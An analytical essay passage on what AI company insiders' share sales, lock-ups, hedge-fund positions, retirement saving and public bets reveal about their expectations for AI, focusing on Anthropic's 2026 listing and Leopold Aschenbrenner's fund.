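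Taxes can have a similar effect. Some employees hold options that get favorable US tax treatment if they keep the shares for at least a year after exercising the option and two years after receiving it. An employee who sells too early may owe federal income tax of up to 37% on her gain, compared with at most 23.8% if she waits. For someone who pays the top rates and whose shares cost almost nothing, waiting a few months is better unless the price falls by more than about 17%. This estimate leaves out state taxes and the alternative minimum tax, which can change the result. Other employees have already met the conditions and get no further tax benefit from waiting.

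People who plan to give their shares away may also ignore a tender offer. A US holder who donates shares that have risen in value generally pays no capital gains tax, so giving the shares can be better than selling them and giving the cash. Listed shares are also easier for a charity to value and sell, which gives donors a reason to wait until the company goes public. But someone who has promised money to a charity this year may sell in the first tender offer open to her.

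OpenAI's staff had learned from experience that they could get a higher price by waiting to sell. The company's valuation rose from about $80 billion in the 2023 deal to $157 billion in 2024 and $500 billion in 2025. Some employees may have kept their shares because they expected the price to keep rising, as investors often do in a bubble. Others may have judged that the increases reflected real progress. The total value of shares sold doesn't show how many employees held for each reason.

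### Data that would make the companies comparable

The most useful figure would be each eligible person's take-up, meaning the value they sold divided by the most they were allowed to sell. A company-wide average is less useful because it hides differences between people. An average of 50% could mean that everyone sold half, as people who want to spread their risk might do, or that half the staff sold everything and the rest sold nothing, which would suggest a sharp disagreement about the company's future.

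An observer would also need to know how many eligible people sold nothing, how many reached the cap, and how much vested stock each person kept. Separate figures for current and former employees would help. So would data, perhaps from surveys, on how much of their total wealth a few of these people had in the company. The price needs a benchmark, ideally what outside investors were bidding in the week staff had to decide.

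Even with all of this, the two companies would still differ in share price and in the prospect of a listing. A comparison within one company would avoid this problem, because researchers who work on unreleased models and employees in finance or sales are offered the same price on the same day and are waiting for the same listing. If researchers regularly kept more of their shares than colleagues with similar holdings and similar tax bills, the likeliest explanation would be that they had seen something encouraging in the models. If they sold more, that would be a warning, and one that executives are unlikely to give in speeches. OpenAI and Anthropic could each make this comparison from their own records.

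## Who sold when Anthropic went public

In the spring tender offer, Anthropic's staff had sold fewer shares than investors wanted to buy. They got another chance to sell on November 19, 2026, when the company's shares began trading on Nasdaq. A listing reveals more about who sells than a tender offer does, because the company must publish a prospectus that names the existing holders who are selling and explains when the others may sell. The seven co-founders each sold a small part of their holdings in the offering, one director bought shares, and the finance chief sold some the following week. Thousands of employees could sell too, but nobody has published how much they sold.

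Reports of Anthropic's value differ because some count shares not yet issued. The company had 13.4 billion shares outstanding after the offering, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). At the offer price of $83, they were worth about $1.1 trillion. A fully diluted count adds the shares Anthropic would issue if holders exercised options, restricted stock units vested and lenders converted notes into stock. 凤凰网's *Anthropic七名联合创始人拟在IPO中各套现2.5亿美元* (2026) gives a fully diluted value of $1.404 trillion at $78 a share. This implies 18 billion shares, worth about $1.5 trillion at $83.

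### Seven identical sales

Each co-founder sold 3,378,378 shares at $83, for about $280 million. When Anthropic (2026) announced the price on November 18, it said existing holders were selling 23,648,646 shares, exactly seven times each co-founder's amount. On November 10 the company had proposed a price of $70 to $78. At the $74 midpoint, 3,378,378 shares would bring in $250 million, so the founders had evidently decided to sell that much each. Each received about $30 million more because investors ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer and the banks raised the price, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026).

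Anthropic's seven founders probably agreed together on how much to sell, so an observer should treat their sales as a single piece of evidence. If each had acted on their own opinion of the company's prospects, they would not all have arrived at the same number. Gerut (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* that the founders own nearly equal stakes and that the company pays them under a philosophy of internal pay parity.

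Anthropic's seven co-founders each sold only about 1.4% of their holdings when the company went public. That percentage is based on the holdings in the first public filing, which *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists as 232 million to 244 million shares per founder, including some options and RSUs.

The founders could probably have sold more. The banks bought an extra 147 million shares from Anthropic to meet demand, and if the founders had sold those shares instead, each would have received another $1.7 billion. They also didn't need to keep their shares for the votes. Anthropic's registration statement describes a special share, owned by a company that the seven founders set up, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits. However, heavy selling by founders might have frightened investors and lowered the price,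 so even a founder with serious doubts had a reason to sell little. The size of the sale therefore doesn't suggest that the founders had doubts, and it is only mild evidence that they were confident.

Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, suggested that the founders had seen trouble coming, but granted that nobody could determine their motives. The dates on the Form 4s probably added to this impression. Dario and Daniela Amodei reported selling on November 20, when the share price fell about 9%, but that was the day the offering closed and the banks took the shares. The first public filing, on October 26, had already named all seven founders as sellers, and the number of shares had been public since November 10.

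财联社's *Anthropic破发背后* (2026) reports that, according to Dario Amodei's form, Anthropic also withheld 345,011 of his shares, worth about $28.6 million, to pay income tax on his RSUs. Like the probable tax withholding at Nvidia in June, this is not evidence of what the shareholder believes.

### Why the later price is no guide

The table shows share prices after the offering and the value at each price of the shares one founder sold. The first-day close comes from *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The December price is an estimate based on Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026), which put the shares about 45% above the offer price.

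| Date | Share price | Value of one founder's sold shares |
|---|---|---|
| November 18, offer price | $83.00 | $280 million |
| November 19, first trade | $111.50 | $377 million |
| November 19, close | about $97 | $328 million |
| November 20, close | $88.30 | $298 million |
| November 24, close | $81.91 | $277 million |
| November 25 | about $75 | $255 million |
| December 4 | about $120 | $407 million |

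On November 24 the founders' sale appeared well timed, although it had saved each of them less than $4 million. By December 4 each had missed a gain of about $126 million. Neither result changes what they thought of Anthropic when they decided to sell.

A later fall in the share price would be evidence about the founders' beliefs only if they had known it was coming. Much of what moved the shares came from outside the company, including the high inflation figures, new tariffs and turmoil around Jensen Huang at Nvidia that Tangermann mentions. AI shares also swing widely. If Anthropic's volatility is 60% a year, a rise or fall of 12% within two weeks is ordinary. Jeng and colleagues needed more than half a million trades to measure what insiders know, so one sale followed by two weeks of prices is too little data to show what the founders knew.

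### Who may sell, and when

Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. The table combines details from MarketWatch, Novaknown and 财联社.

| Date | Who may sell | How much |
|---|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | Employees, former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders | 10% of their locked-up shares, up to 315 million |
| December 15 and January 5 | Larger holders | Up to 303 million shares on each date |
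| January 19 and February 2 | Larger holders | Up to 353 million shares on each date |
| Just after the 2026 annual results | Employees and others | About 1.7 billion shares, including another 35% of employees' holdings |
| After the results for early 2027, or in mid-May if that is sooner | Founders | Up to 29% of their restricted shares |
| Later in 2027 | All groups | The rest, in steps |

Each founder still owns shares worth around $20 billion or more, but none has been free to sell since the offering. Keeping the shares is therefore no evidence of confidence in Anthropic, because a founder who had privately lost faith would have had to keep them too. The founders can next choose whether to sell in the spring of 2027, when each may sell about 69 million shares, 20 times as many as in the offering.

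The founders accepted a lock-up that limited sales of most of their shares for up to a year, about twice the customary 180 days. Anyone who expected AI shares to collapse by the summer of 2027 would have expected to lose a lot of money by agreeing to this. But refusing a normal lock-up would have alarmed investors, so most doubters would have signed one too. The first six months of the restriction are therefore almost no evidence of what the founders believed, and the second six months are weak evidence.

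Employees had slightly more freedom to sell in November. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, puts their combined equity at $232 billion. That averages $44 million for each of about 5,300 employees, though many must own far less. If the 10% limit applied evenly, an employee with the average amount could sell about $4.4 million of shares. By the implied-return calculation described earlier, someone with nearly all her wealth in one volatile stock should want to sell much more than a tenth of it unless she is extraordinarily optimistic. Most believers and most doubters would therefore have sold the full 10%, so even complete records of first-day sales would have done little to distinguish the two groups.

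No public records show how many shares employees sold. Investors traded 857 million shares on the first day, according to MarketWatch, so employees could have sold all 315 million or hardly any. These employees include some very senior people. Benjamin Mann has worked at Anthropic since it began, and people often call him a co-founder. But the filing does not count him among the seven or disclose his stake, so outsiders may never learn whether he sold.

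### The director who bought and the finance chief who sold

Chris Liddell, an Anthropic director, bought 60,240 shares in the offering at $83 each, the most he could buy with $5 million. Insiders' purchases have generally been better evidence than their sales, but this one was unusually attractive because there were six orders for every share available, so the price was likely to jump when trading began. The first trade was 34% higher. Almost anyone offered shares at $83 would have bought them, whatever they thought of AI.

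Liddell could not quickly resell the shares at a profit, though, because of the six-month rule on insiders' trading profits, so he had to be willing to own them until May. How much confidence that required depends on whether $5 million is a large or small part of his savings.

Seven technology companies also bought Anthropic shares at $83, in a private sale worth $26.0 billion. Anthropic names them as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. They invested their shareholders' money and may get some of it back as sales, because all seven make chips or rent out computing power. Liddell's purchase was tiny by comparison, but he will bear any loss himself.

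Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, made the first open-market sale that any Anthropic director or officer is known to have reported. On November 27 he used options to buy 830,000 shares at $1.299 each and sold them the same day for about $75 million. His Form 4 (SEC, 2026) does not mark the sale as part of a 10b5-1 plan, so he probably chose the date recently. He sold two thirds of the shares at between $90.00 and $90.05, which suggests he had set a $90 minimum. The shares would have sold for about $25 million more a week later.

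Rao sold about 5% of the shares, RSUs and options listed on the form. The remainder was worth roughly $1.3 billion, but he could not have sold most of it. The vesting dates on the form indicate that he and a family trust or similar vehicle he controlled had about 8.5 million vested options before the sale, and he sold nearly 10% of them. Non-founder insiders could sell only 10% of their locked-up holdings at this stage. If that limit counted only vested holdings, Rao may have sold almost everything he was allowed to, so the sale doesn't show how much more he wanted to sell.

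### The promise to give most of it away

All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. The pledged shares are worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the filing describes the pledges as voluntary and not legally binding. The pledge is weak evidence because making it costs the founders nothing. If they kept it, they would give up a great deal of money, and their later trades would be much harder to interpret.

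To keep the promise, each founder must part with about 190 million shares, more than 50 times as many as each sold in the offering. Even a founder with complete faith in Anthropic would have to do this, so anyone interpreting large sales in 2027 will need to know where the money went.

Founders can also give shares directly to charity. Dario Amodei has put 4.6 million shares, more than he sold in the offering, into donor-advised funds. These are charitable accounts from which a donor can recommend grants but cannot take the money back. A reporter who adds up every disposal on a founder's Form 4s could easily describe the gifts, as well as the sales, as cashing out.

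A founder might even sell sooner because he expects AI to progress quickly. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told AsiaOne that the sense of peril and promise around AI should make its new donors act more urgently. A founder who thinks the next three years will largely decide whether advanced AI is safe may want to pay for safety research now, even if he expects his shares to double by 2030. A colleague who expects slow progress can wait and give more later.

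Anthropic's giving program matches employees' gifts of equity with company shares, so an employee who plans to donate has a reason to keep shares she would otherwise sell. Most staff cannot sell or give away the bulk of their holdings until spring, and some who appear to be holding out of confidence may be waiting for the match.

### Listings where no insider sold

No existing holders sold shares in the 2026 offerings of SpaceX and Cerebras, so neither company drew headlines about founders cashing out. This does not mean that their insiders were more confident than Anthropic's. A company and its banks decide whether an offering includes existing holders' shares, and SpaceX's staff had less need to sell because they could already do so in regular tender offers.

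The absence of insider sales in SpaceX's June offering also did not protect the investors who bought. SpaceX offered its shares at $135, and on July 23 they closed at $118.24, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*. When the first lock-up later expired, the number of shares that the public could trade more than doubled, The Standard reported. Insiders who had sold nothing in the offering could then sell in large numbers, so it would have been premature to take the absence of sales as a sign of commitment.

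The Information's *Cerebras' Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* reports that Cerebras's shares fell sharply in the six months after its listing, which hurt employees who had kept theirs. Those employees presumably knew the company's chips and customers better than most outside investors. Anyone who was free to sell but chose to hold probably believed in the price, and lost money as a result. Colleagues who held only because a lock-up barred them from selling lost just as much per share.

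## Researchers' own investments and savings

Lock-ups and transfer rules do not apply to the money that AI researchers hold outside their employer's shares, so they can put it into chip makers, an index fund or a house, or spend it. These choices could be good evidence of what they expect from AI in general, because they don't have to bet on their own employer. Hardly any of these choices are public. The main exception is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who built a hedge fund on his forecasts. A hedge fund invests for wealthy clients and can borrow money or bet on falling prices.

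### A fund built on a forecast

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. According to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*, OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, an account he disputes. That June he published "Situational Awareness", an essay predicting rapid AI progress, and in September he founded a fund with the same name. The blogger kiankyars pieced together the fund's history from public records in *Situational Awareness LP* (2026). Its first backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. By March 2026 the main fund had raised $1.76 billion from 93 investors.

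The fund's strategy depended on more than AI progress. It bought shares in companies that supply what AI developers run short of, such as electricity, data centers and memory chips. It also shorted software companies such as Salesforce and Intuit, borrowing their shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. The Free Press' *How to Lose 35 Billion* explains that Aschenbrenner expected AI models to destroy much of the software business. He could be right about the models and still lose money if the suppliers' shares were already overpriced or if software companies lasted longer than he expected.

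### What a 13F filing shows and omits

Outsiders follow the fund mainly through Form 13F, a quarterly report to the SEC. Investment managers who control at least $100 million of US-listed shares and similar securities must file it within 45 days of the quarter's end, according to Seward & Kissel's *August 4 2026 SKRC Weekly* (2026). The form lists the shares and options a manager held on the last day of the quarter. It leaves out short sales, cash, stakes in private companies, many foreign shares, and any later trades.

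| Quarter's end | Reported total | Notable contents |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | $5.5 billion | Mostly shares, led by Bloom Energy, plus options on CoreWeave and Intel |
| March 31, 2026 | $13.7 billion | $8.5 billion of put options on chip makers |
| June 30, 2026 | $20.2 billion | Shares in SanDisk, Micron, Bloom Energy, Nebius and CoreWeave, among others |
| September 30, 2026 | $1.6 billion | $441 million of SharonAI shares and about $1 billion of call options |

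These totals are a poor measure of enthusiasm for AI. Put options, which gain value when a share price falls, made up 62% of the March total reported in Bankless' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Files Quarterly Investment Disclosure*. They may have been bets against chip makers or insurance for the fund's other holdings, and the form doesn't show which. The form also counts an option at the full value of the shares it covers, so an option on $1 million of shares appears as $1 million even if the fund paid only $50,000 for it.

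The reported holdings of Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund were 92% lower in September than in June, but Beren (2026) warned in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter* that the drop was hard to interpret. The September total did not include the fund's stake in Anthropic, which was still a private company. In July, buyers had agreed to pay $3.5 billion for that stake, more than twice the September total. 晓静 (2026) reports in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* that the fund has also invested in the Asian memory makers SK Hynix and Kioxia and in Fluidstack, a private computing company.

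The reporting delay can matter even more. The filing for June was due on August 14, and by then the fund had sold most of the portfolio listed in it.

### The collapse in July

The Decoder reports that the fund gained 439% in the first half of 2026 and, at its peak, had $45 billion of assets and eight employees. It had also borrowed heavily to enlarge its bets. In July AI shares fell sharply, the software shares it had bet against rose, and its lenders demanded more collateral. According to 张's *华尔街“AI股神”7月单月亏67%，清仓后致信道歉*, the fund sold about $16 billion of listed holdings at a discount to Citadel, a larger hedge fund, in less than 36 hours, and lost 67% for the month.

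Lenders forced the sale, so it is not evidence that Aschenbrenner had lost faith in AI. He had more choice over the fund's stake in Anthropic. The fund agreed late one Wednesday to sell the stake to a group led by the investment firms Greenoaks and Sequoia, then backed out on Thursday morning. He evidently preferred the shares to $3.5 billion, even when the fund badly needed cash, though the deal with Citadel may have made selling them unnecessary.

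The call options in the September filing are also more informative than the drop in the total. They gain value when share prices rise, and the fund held them after it was free of its lenders. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* describes the holdings as a substantial new bet on AI companies.

Merton's rule gives a sense of how optimistic a person would have to be to borrow heavily when their own money is at stake. Suppose, with an invented figure, that a manager holds AI shares worth three times his capital. If the portfolio's volatility is 50% and his risk aversion, γ, is 2, he must expect the shares to beat cash by 150 percentage points a year. With a γ of 1, the level of risk gamblers call "full Kelly", he must still expect 75 points. In The Free Press's view, Aschenbrenner ran the fund at that level of risk. At three times capital, a 22% fall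 in the shares would lose about two thirds of the money. Few people can sincerely expect such returns every year. If Aschenbrenner borrowed on anything like that scale, the more likely explanation is that he was unusually willing to take risks and that most of the money belonged to others.

### How much of the money was his

kiankyars found in a March 2026 regulatory filing that the fund's management firm and connected people owned about 4% of the fund. The fund then had $9.3 billion of gross assets, so their combined stake was worth at most about $370 million, and less if some of those assets were bought with loans. That is a large sum for anyone in their twenties, but clients bore about 96% of any losses.

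Fees also give the manager more to gain from a bet than to lose. FINTRX's *Situational Awareness LP* lists asset-based and performance-based fees but not their rates. Suppose a manager has $100 million of his own money in a $2.5 billion fund and keeps a fifth of his clients' profits. He is considering a bet that will either raise or cut the fund's value by 50%. If it succeeds, he makes $50 million on his own money and $240 million in fees. If it fails, he loses $50 million. He breaks even on average if the bet has about a 15% chance of success, whereas his clients need about a 56% chance because they pay the fee. This example ignores the future fees he would lose if clients left, but it shows why a fund's size is poor evidence of its manager's confidence.

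The share of his own wealth that Aschenbrenner put in the fund is better evidence of his beliefs. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that he had invested almost all of his net worth in it. If that is true, he took the same percentage losses as his clients on nearly all his savings. Outsiders can't check the claim. Clients also like managers to invest alongside them, so even a manager with doubts has a reason to invest. Aschenbrenner also owns more than half of the management firm, which can earn fees for as long as clients stay.

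He may well have ended September richer than he began the year. The fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% since January, according to Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*. An investment of $100 in January would have grown to $539 by the end of June, and the 65% loss would have reduced it to $189.

In his November 24 letter to investors, Aschenbrenner made his boldest forecasts yet. He predicts superintelligence in 2028 and says that progress in 2027 alone may exceed that of the previous three years. He also expects Nvidia to lose its protection from competitors. Yet the fund has reduced its risk by ending its borrowing and suspending short selling. This caution is compatible with his forecasts, since someone can be sure about 2028 without knowing what share prices will do next month. But the letter went to clients whose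 money he wants to keep, so it is weaker evidence of his beliefs than the portfolio. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reports that he is exploring a return to trading with borrowed money, and Dina notes that he expects any future borrowing to be at lower levels.

He is also a poor guide to what people inside AI companies now know, because he left OpenAI more than two years ago and whatever he learned there about unreleased models is long out of date.

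### Researchers who have stopped saving

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, told The Atlantic that he does not save for retirement. "I just don't expect the world to be around," he said, as quoted by Tangermann in *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, also told the magazine that he doubted humanity would be around when he reached retirement age, but that does not mean he has stopped saving.

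Elon Musk has argued, more optimistically, that saving for retirement will be irrelevant because AI will create abundance (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). Musk is so rich that his retirement doesn't depend on saving, so he risks nothing by saying this. Soares does give something up by not saving, but he campaigns on the danger of AI and would look inconsistent if he were carefully building a pension.

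No survey seems to have asked AI researchers how much they save. The closest is a poll of about 200 Business Insider newsletter readers, reported in Briefly's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement*. In that poll, 6% said they would leave their retirement to AI, and about 94% planned to keep saving. These readers chose to answer, and there is no reason to think many of them work in AI. The public evidence about researchers' saving is therefore a few statements to journalists and some forum comments, mostly from people who wanted to discuss the subject.

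### The argument from interest rates

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish have applied a version of this idea to whole markets. People who expect to be very rich or dead in ten years have reason to save less and borrow more, because an extra dollar then would be worth little or nothing to them. If many people acted on such beliefs, there would be fewer lenders and interest rates would rise. Long-term rates were low when the economists first made this argument in 2023, so they concluded that investors as a whole did not expect AI to cause explosive growth or extinction in the next few decades.

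For one person, a simplified version of the argument is that saving is at the right level when

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is a person's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that makes savings useless, and g is how fast she expects her own spending to grow. The risk aversion from Merton's rule, γ, also measures how quickly extra money loses its value to her as she gets richer. If ρ is 1%, δ is 0, γ is 2 and g is 1.5%, the right side is 4%, so a person who can borrow or save at 4% has no reason to change how much she does of either. If she comes to believe in a 10% yearly chance of catastrophe, the right side rises to 14%. If she instead expects her spending to grow by 10% a year, it rises to 21%. In both cases she should borrow at 4% and spend the money now.

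A researcher's saving rate alone is weak evidence of how much AI progress she expects, because that expectation can push saving in either direction. It might lead her to run down her savings or take out the largest loans she can get. But if she expects AI shares to return 30% a year, she has a strong reason to save and buy them. Aschenbrenner and Soares both take the prospect of superintelligence very seriously, yet Aschenbrenner has reportedly invested nearly everything he owns, while Soares has stopped saving for retirement.

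Belief in AI can also lower g. The forum essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most human work, will replace workers and leave people dependent on what they own. A researcher who expects to lose her salary should therefore save more. In the forum discussion *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, a computer science student plans to buy shares in AI companies for this reason. *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* says most of its readers probably don't have time to save enough to live on, but still recommends an emergency fund.

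### Why believers may save anyway

Even people who are fairly sure that their savings will be useless should usually save something. A dollar that earns 5% a year after inflation grows to $4.32 in 30 years. If a researcher sees an 80% chance that AI will make that money worthless by then, its expected value is still 86 cents. If the money does keep its value, she would have it when she has no salary and needs it most. A commenter in *Rational retirement plans* similarly says that short timelines justify saving less for retirement, but probably not zero.

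Employers often make saving even more attractive. Suppose a company adds 50 cents to every dollar an employee puts into her retirement account. She contributes $10,000 and receives $5,000. If she withdraws everything a few years later and pays a 10% early-withdrawal penalty, she has $13,500 before income tax, even if the investments have earned nothing. The deal is worth taking even if she expects superintelligence in 2030, so her contributions don't show that she expects to retire in 2060. Many people also enroll when they start a job and never revisit the decision.

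Borrowing would be a stronger signal, but banks limit it. They lend according to income and collateral, charge high rates on loans without collateral, and usually require repayments to start within weeks. A long fixed-rate mortgage comes closest to the loan the theory implies, but many people want one for reasons unrelated to AI. An engineer with millions of dollars of unvested shares also has a reason to borrow, since she expects to be richer soon whether or not AI transforms the economy.

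### What a proper study would need

Researchers could get better evidence by adapting the approach of Cheng and colleagues' study of mortgage managers' homes. They would need to choose people without regard to what they had said about AI or money, perhaps from the author lists of technical papers in a given year. They would also need a comparison group with similar pay and share windfalls but no special knowledge of AI, such as engineers at other technology companies whose shares had risen sharply.

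US property records would show which homes AI researchers bought and how much they borrowed. But San Francisco house prices depend partly on the wealth of AI employees, so buying there is partly a bet on AI. Someone who expects AI companies to collapse should avoid buying there, while someone who expects catastrophe might buy with the largest mortgage available. Property records alone could not show whether a buyer believes that AI will advance or that AI companies will be profitable.

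Records of retirement contributions, brokerage accounts and debts would be much more useful, but researchers could obtain them only with consent or through anonymized tax or payroll data. They would also have to ask each person beforehand when they expected particular AI abilities to arrive and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. They could then test whether people's forecasts predict their finances after accounting for age, family, income and unvested shares. If 20% of the comparison group and 30% of AI researchers had stopped saving for retirement, a study with about 300 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

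## Public bets and prediction-market trades

A bet pays according to whether a stated event happens by a stated date, so it isolates one forecast in a way that a researcher's saving rate does not. Bets could therefore be the clearest evidence of what AI insiders expect, but few insiders have bet in public, and the amounts are mostly too small to affect how they live. Others appear to have secretly traded larger sums on prediction markets, but on questions such as when a company would release its next product.

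### The probability a bet implies

Suppose someone stakes an amount a to win b on an event that she thinks has probability p. On average she expects to gain p × b and lose (1 − p) × a, so the bet is worth taking only if

p ≥ a ÷ (a + b)

Staking $100 to win $1,000 makes sense for a bettor who thinks the event is at least about 9% likely (100 ÷ 1,100). That is only a minimum, since someone certain of the event would also take the bet. The person on the other side risks $1,000 to win $100, so they should think the event is at most about 9% likely.

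The minimum rises if she may not get the full benefit of winning:

p ≥ a ÷ (a + q × m × b)

Here q is the chance that the loser pays, and m is how much a dollar is worth to the bettor if the event happens, compared with a dollar if it doesn't. If the loser has a 90% chance of paying, the minimum is 10%. If the loser is sure to pay but the event would make the bettor so rich that a dollar was worth half as much to her, the minimum is 17%. If she has to hand over her stake at the start, she also loses the interest on it. Over five years at 5%, that is about $28 whether she wins or loses, which by itself raises the minimum from 9% to nearly 12%.

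Most public bets are tiny compared with what the bettor could afford. Under the Kelly criterion, a gambler's rule for maximizing the long-run growth of wealth, a bettor should stake a fraction p − (1 − p) × a/b of their wealth. An engineer who has $1 million and thinks she has a 20% chance of winning the bet above should stake 12% of it, or $120,000. If she stakes $100, or 0.01% of her wealth, she probably worries more about looking foolish than about losing the money. A commenter on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* complained that small bets allow "cheap signaling", whereas larger ones make people be a little more serious.

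One of the two people in that bet, which runs to 2029, plans to spend his winnings on organizing communities to resist the weakened AI companies if the market crashes. The money would therefore be worth more to him after a crash, which also gave him an unusual reason to make the bet. At odds of five to one, a bettor normally needs to believe he has at least a 17% chance of winning, but that falls to 9% if a dollar would be worth twice as much to him after a crash.

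### Bets on what AI will be able to do

Miles Brundage made the most informative public bet by a recent insider. He had left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years, most recently as its senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI). That December he bet Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry's claims, that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, gives the stakes as $20,000 from Brundage against $2,000 from Marcus, so Brundage should have thought he had at least a 91% chance of winning.

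Neither man will be poorer for losing, because both promised to donate their stakes whoever wins. The odds are unchanged, but the winner only gets to choose the charity that receives the loser's money. Brundage is mainly risking his reputation as a forecaster. He had little reason to exaggerate on behalf of the industry, since he had left his employer and thought that AI development needed "brakes".

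The odds reveal almost nothing about Marcus's beliefs, because anyone who thinks AI has less than a 91% chance of passing would expect to profit from his side of the bet. Marcus and Brundage also warned readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the terms.

Seven of the tasks are things like following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The other three are writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays and making Nobel-caliber discoveries, with little or no human help. Even if AI does the first seven, Brundage needs it to do at least one of these three to win. The 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance soon after the bet began.

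In September 2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) put the number of tasks AI had solved at "approximately zero", which looks too low. One task is to turn published mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. AI systems now write long proofs in that form, though the suggested test requires 20 out of 20. A panel of judges will decide the bet, and Brundage has another year.

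In February 2022, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the dangers of advanced AI, bet on whether AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, with no money at stake. Neither worked for an AI company at the time, and Christiano had left OpenAI about a year earlier. He described the bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave gold an 8% chance and gave AI a 4% chance of solving the contest's hardest problem, according to the prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold above 16%.

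If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit, meaning the odds that he was the better forecaster would double. He had given the event at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so by Bayes' rule an observer who started with even odds between them should end at two to one for Yudkowsky. If AI had failed, the odds would have moved to only about 1.1 to one in Christiano's favor, because he had given failure a 92% chance and Yudkowsky had given it 84%.

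AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) noted that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which met the gold-medal standard and won Yudkowsky the bet. He was somewhat lucky in the exam. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that five of the six problems were of easy or medium difficulty, which had happened only once before since 2000. AI did not solve the hard problem, so Christiano's other forecast was right. With a more typical set of problems, the same AI system might have missed gold, in which case Christiano would have won the bet.

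People who bet against AI progress lost other wagers too. In April 2022 the researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who thought warnings of imminent AGI were overstated, offered to bet up to $1,000 at even odds. They would win if AI reached no more than one of a list of milestones by the start of 2026. The list included Olympiad gold, high scores on several AI tests and a robot that could reliably unload a dishwasher. Two people accepted. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, two years before the deadline.

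Neither was an insider when they made the offer, but in 2025 they helped found Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI systems. The years they are putting into it are a much larger commitment than $1,000 and better evidence of what they believe now.

Barnett took the opposite side in a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, who regularly bets on his opinions. In January 2023 ChatGPT got a D on one of Caplan's economics exams, and Caplan bet that no AI would earn A grades on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. Two months after ChatGPT's D, GPT-4 got an A on the same exam.

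### Bets on events that change what money is worth

Three people who expect AI to transform the economy made a much larger bet in August 2026, staking $60,000 against $240,000, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). They win if inflation-adjusted US output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, in any quarter up to the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against $40,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. The published terms do not list employers, but Albanie co-wrote a 2025 paper on AGI safety as a Google DeepMind researcher, so he, at least, is a current or recent insider.

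The odds imply a 20% chance of explosive growth, but people betting on it may need to be much more confident than that, because they would collect their winnings in a world where many people had become rich. Suppose such growth would double a bettor's spending, and her risk aversion, γ, is 2. Each extra dollar would then be worth a quarter as much to her, so m is 0.25 and the minimum probability at which she would take the bet rises to 50%. If she instead expected to lose her job to AI and become poorer, the winnings would be worth more to her, and she might take the bet at a probability below 20%.

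The same reasoning makes it easier for skeptics to offer generous odds. Ho would have to pay $200,000 only if the economy had grown enormously, and by then he might hardly miss the money. So his bet doesn't prove that he thinks the chance is below 20%.

MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, so their value to him depends on how much good the charity could still do when it received them. The parties adjusted the stakes for inflation but put no money aside, and they trust one another to pay.

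A bet on economic growth tests a different belief from a bet on what AI can do. *zeshen's Shortform* discusses a 2026 wager about AI's effect on wages and inequality. zeshen expects models to beat even optimistic forecasts on tests, while what those tests measure becomes "increasingly disconnected from reality". Someone with that view could sensibly bet on high test scores and against 15% economic growth.

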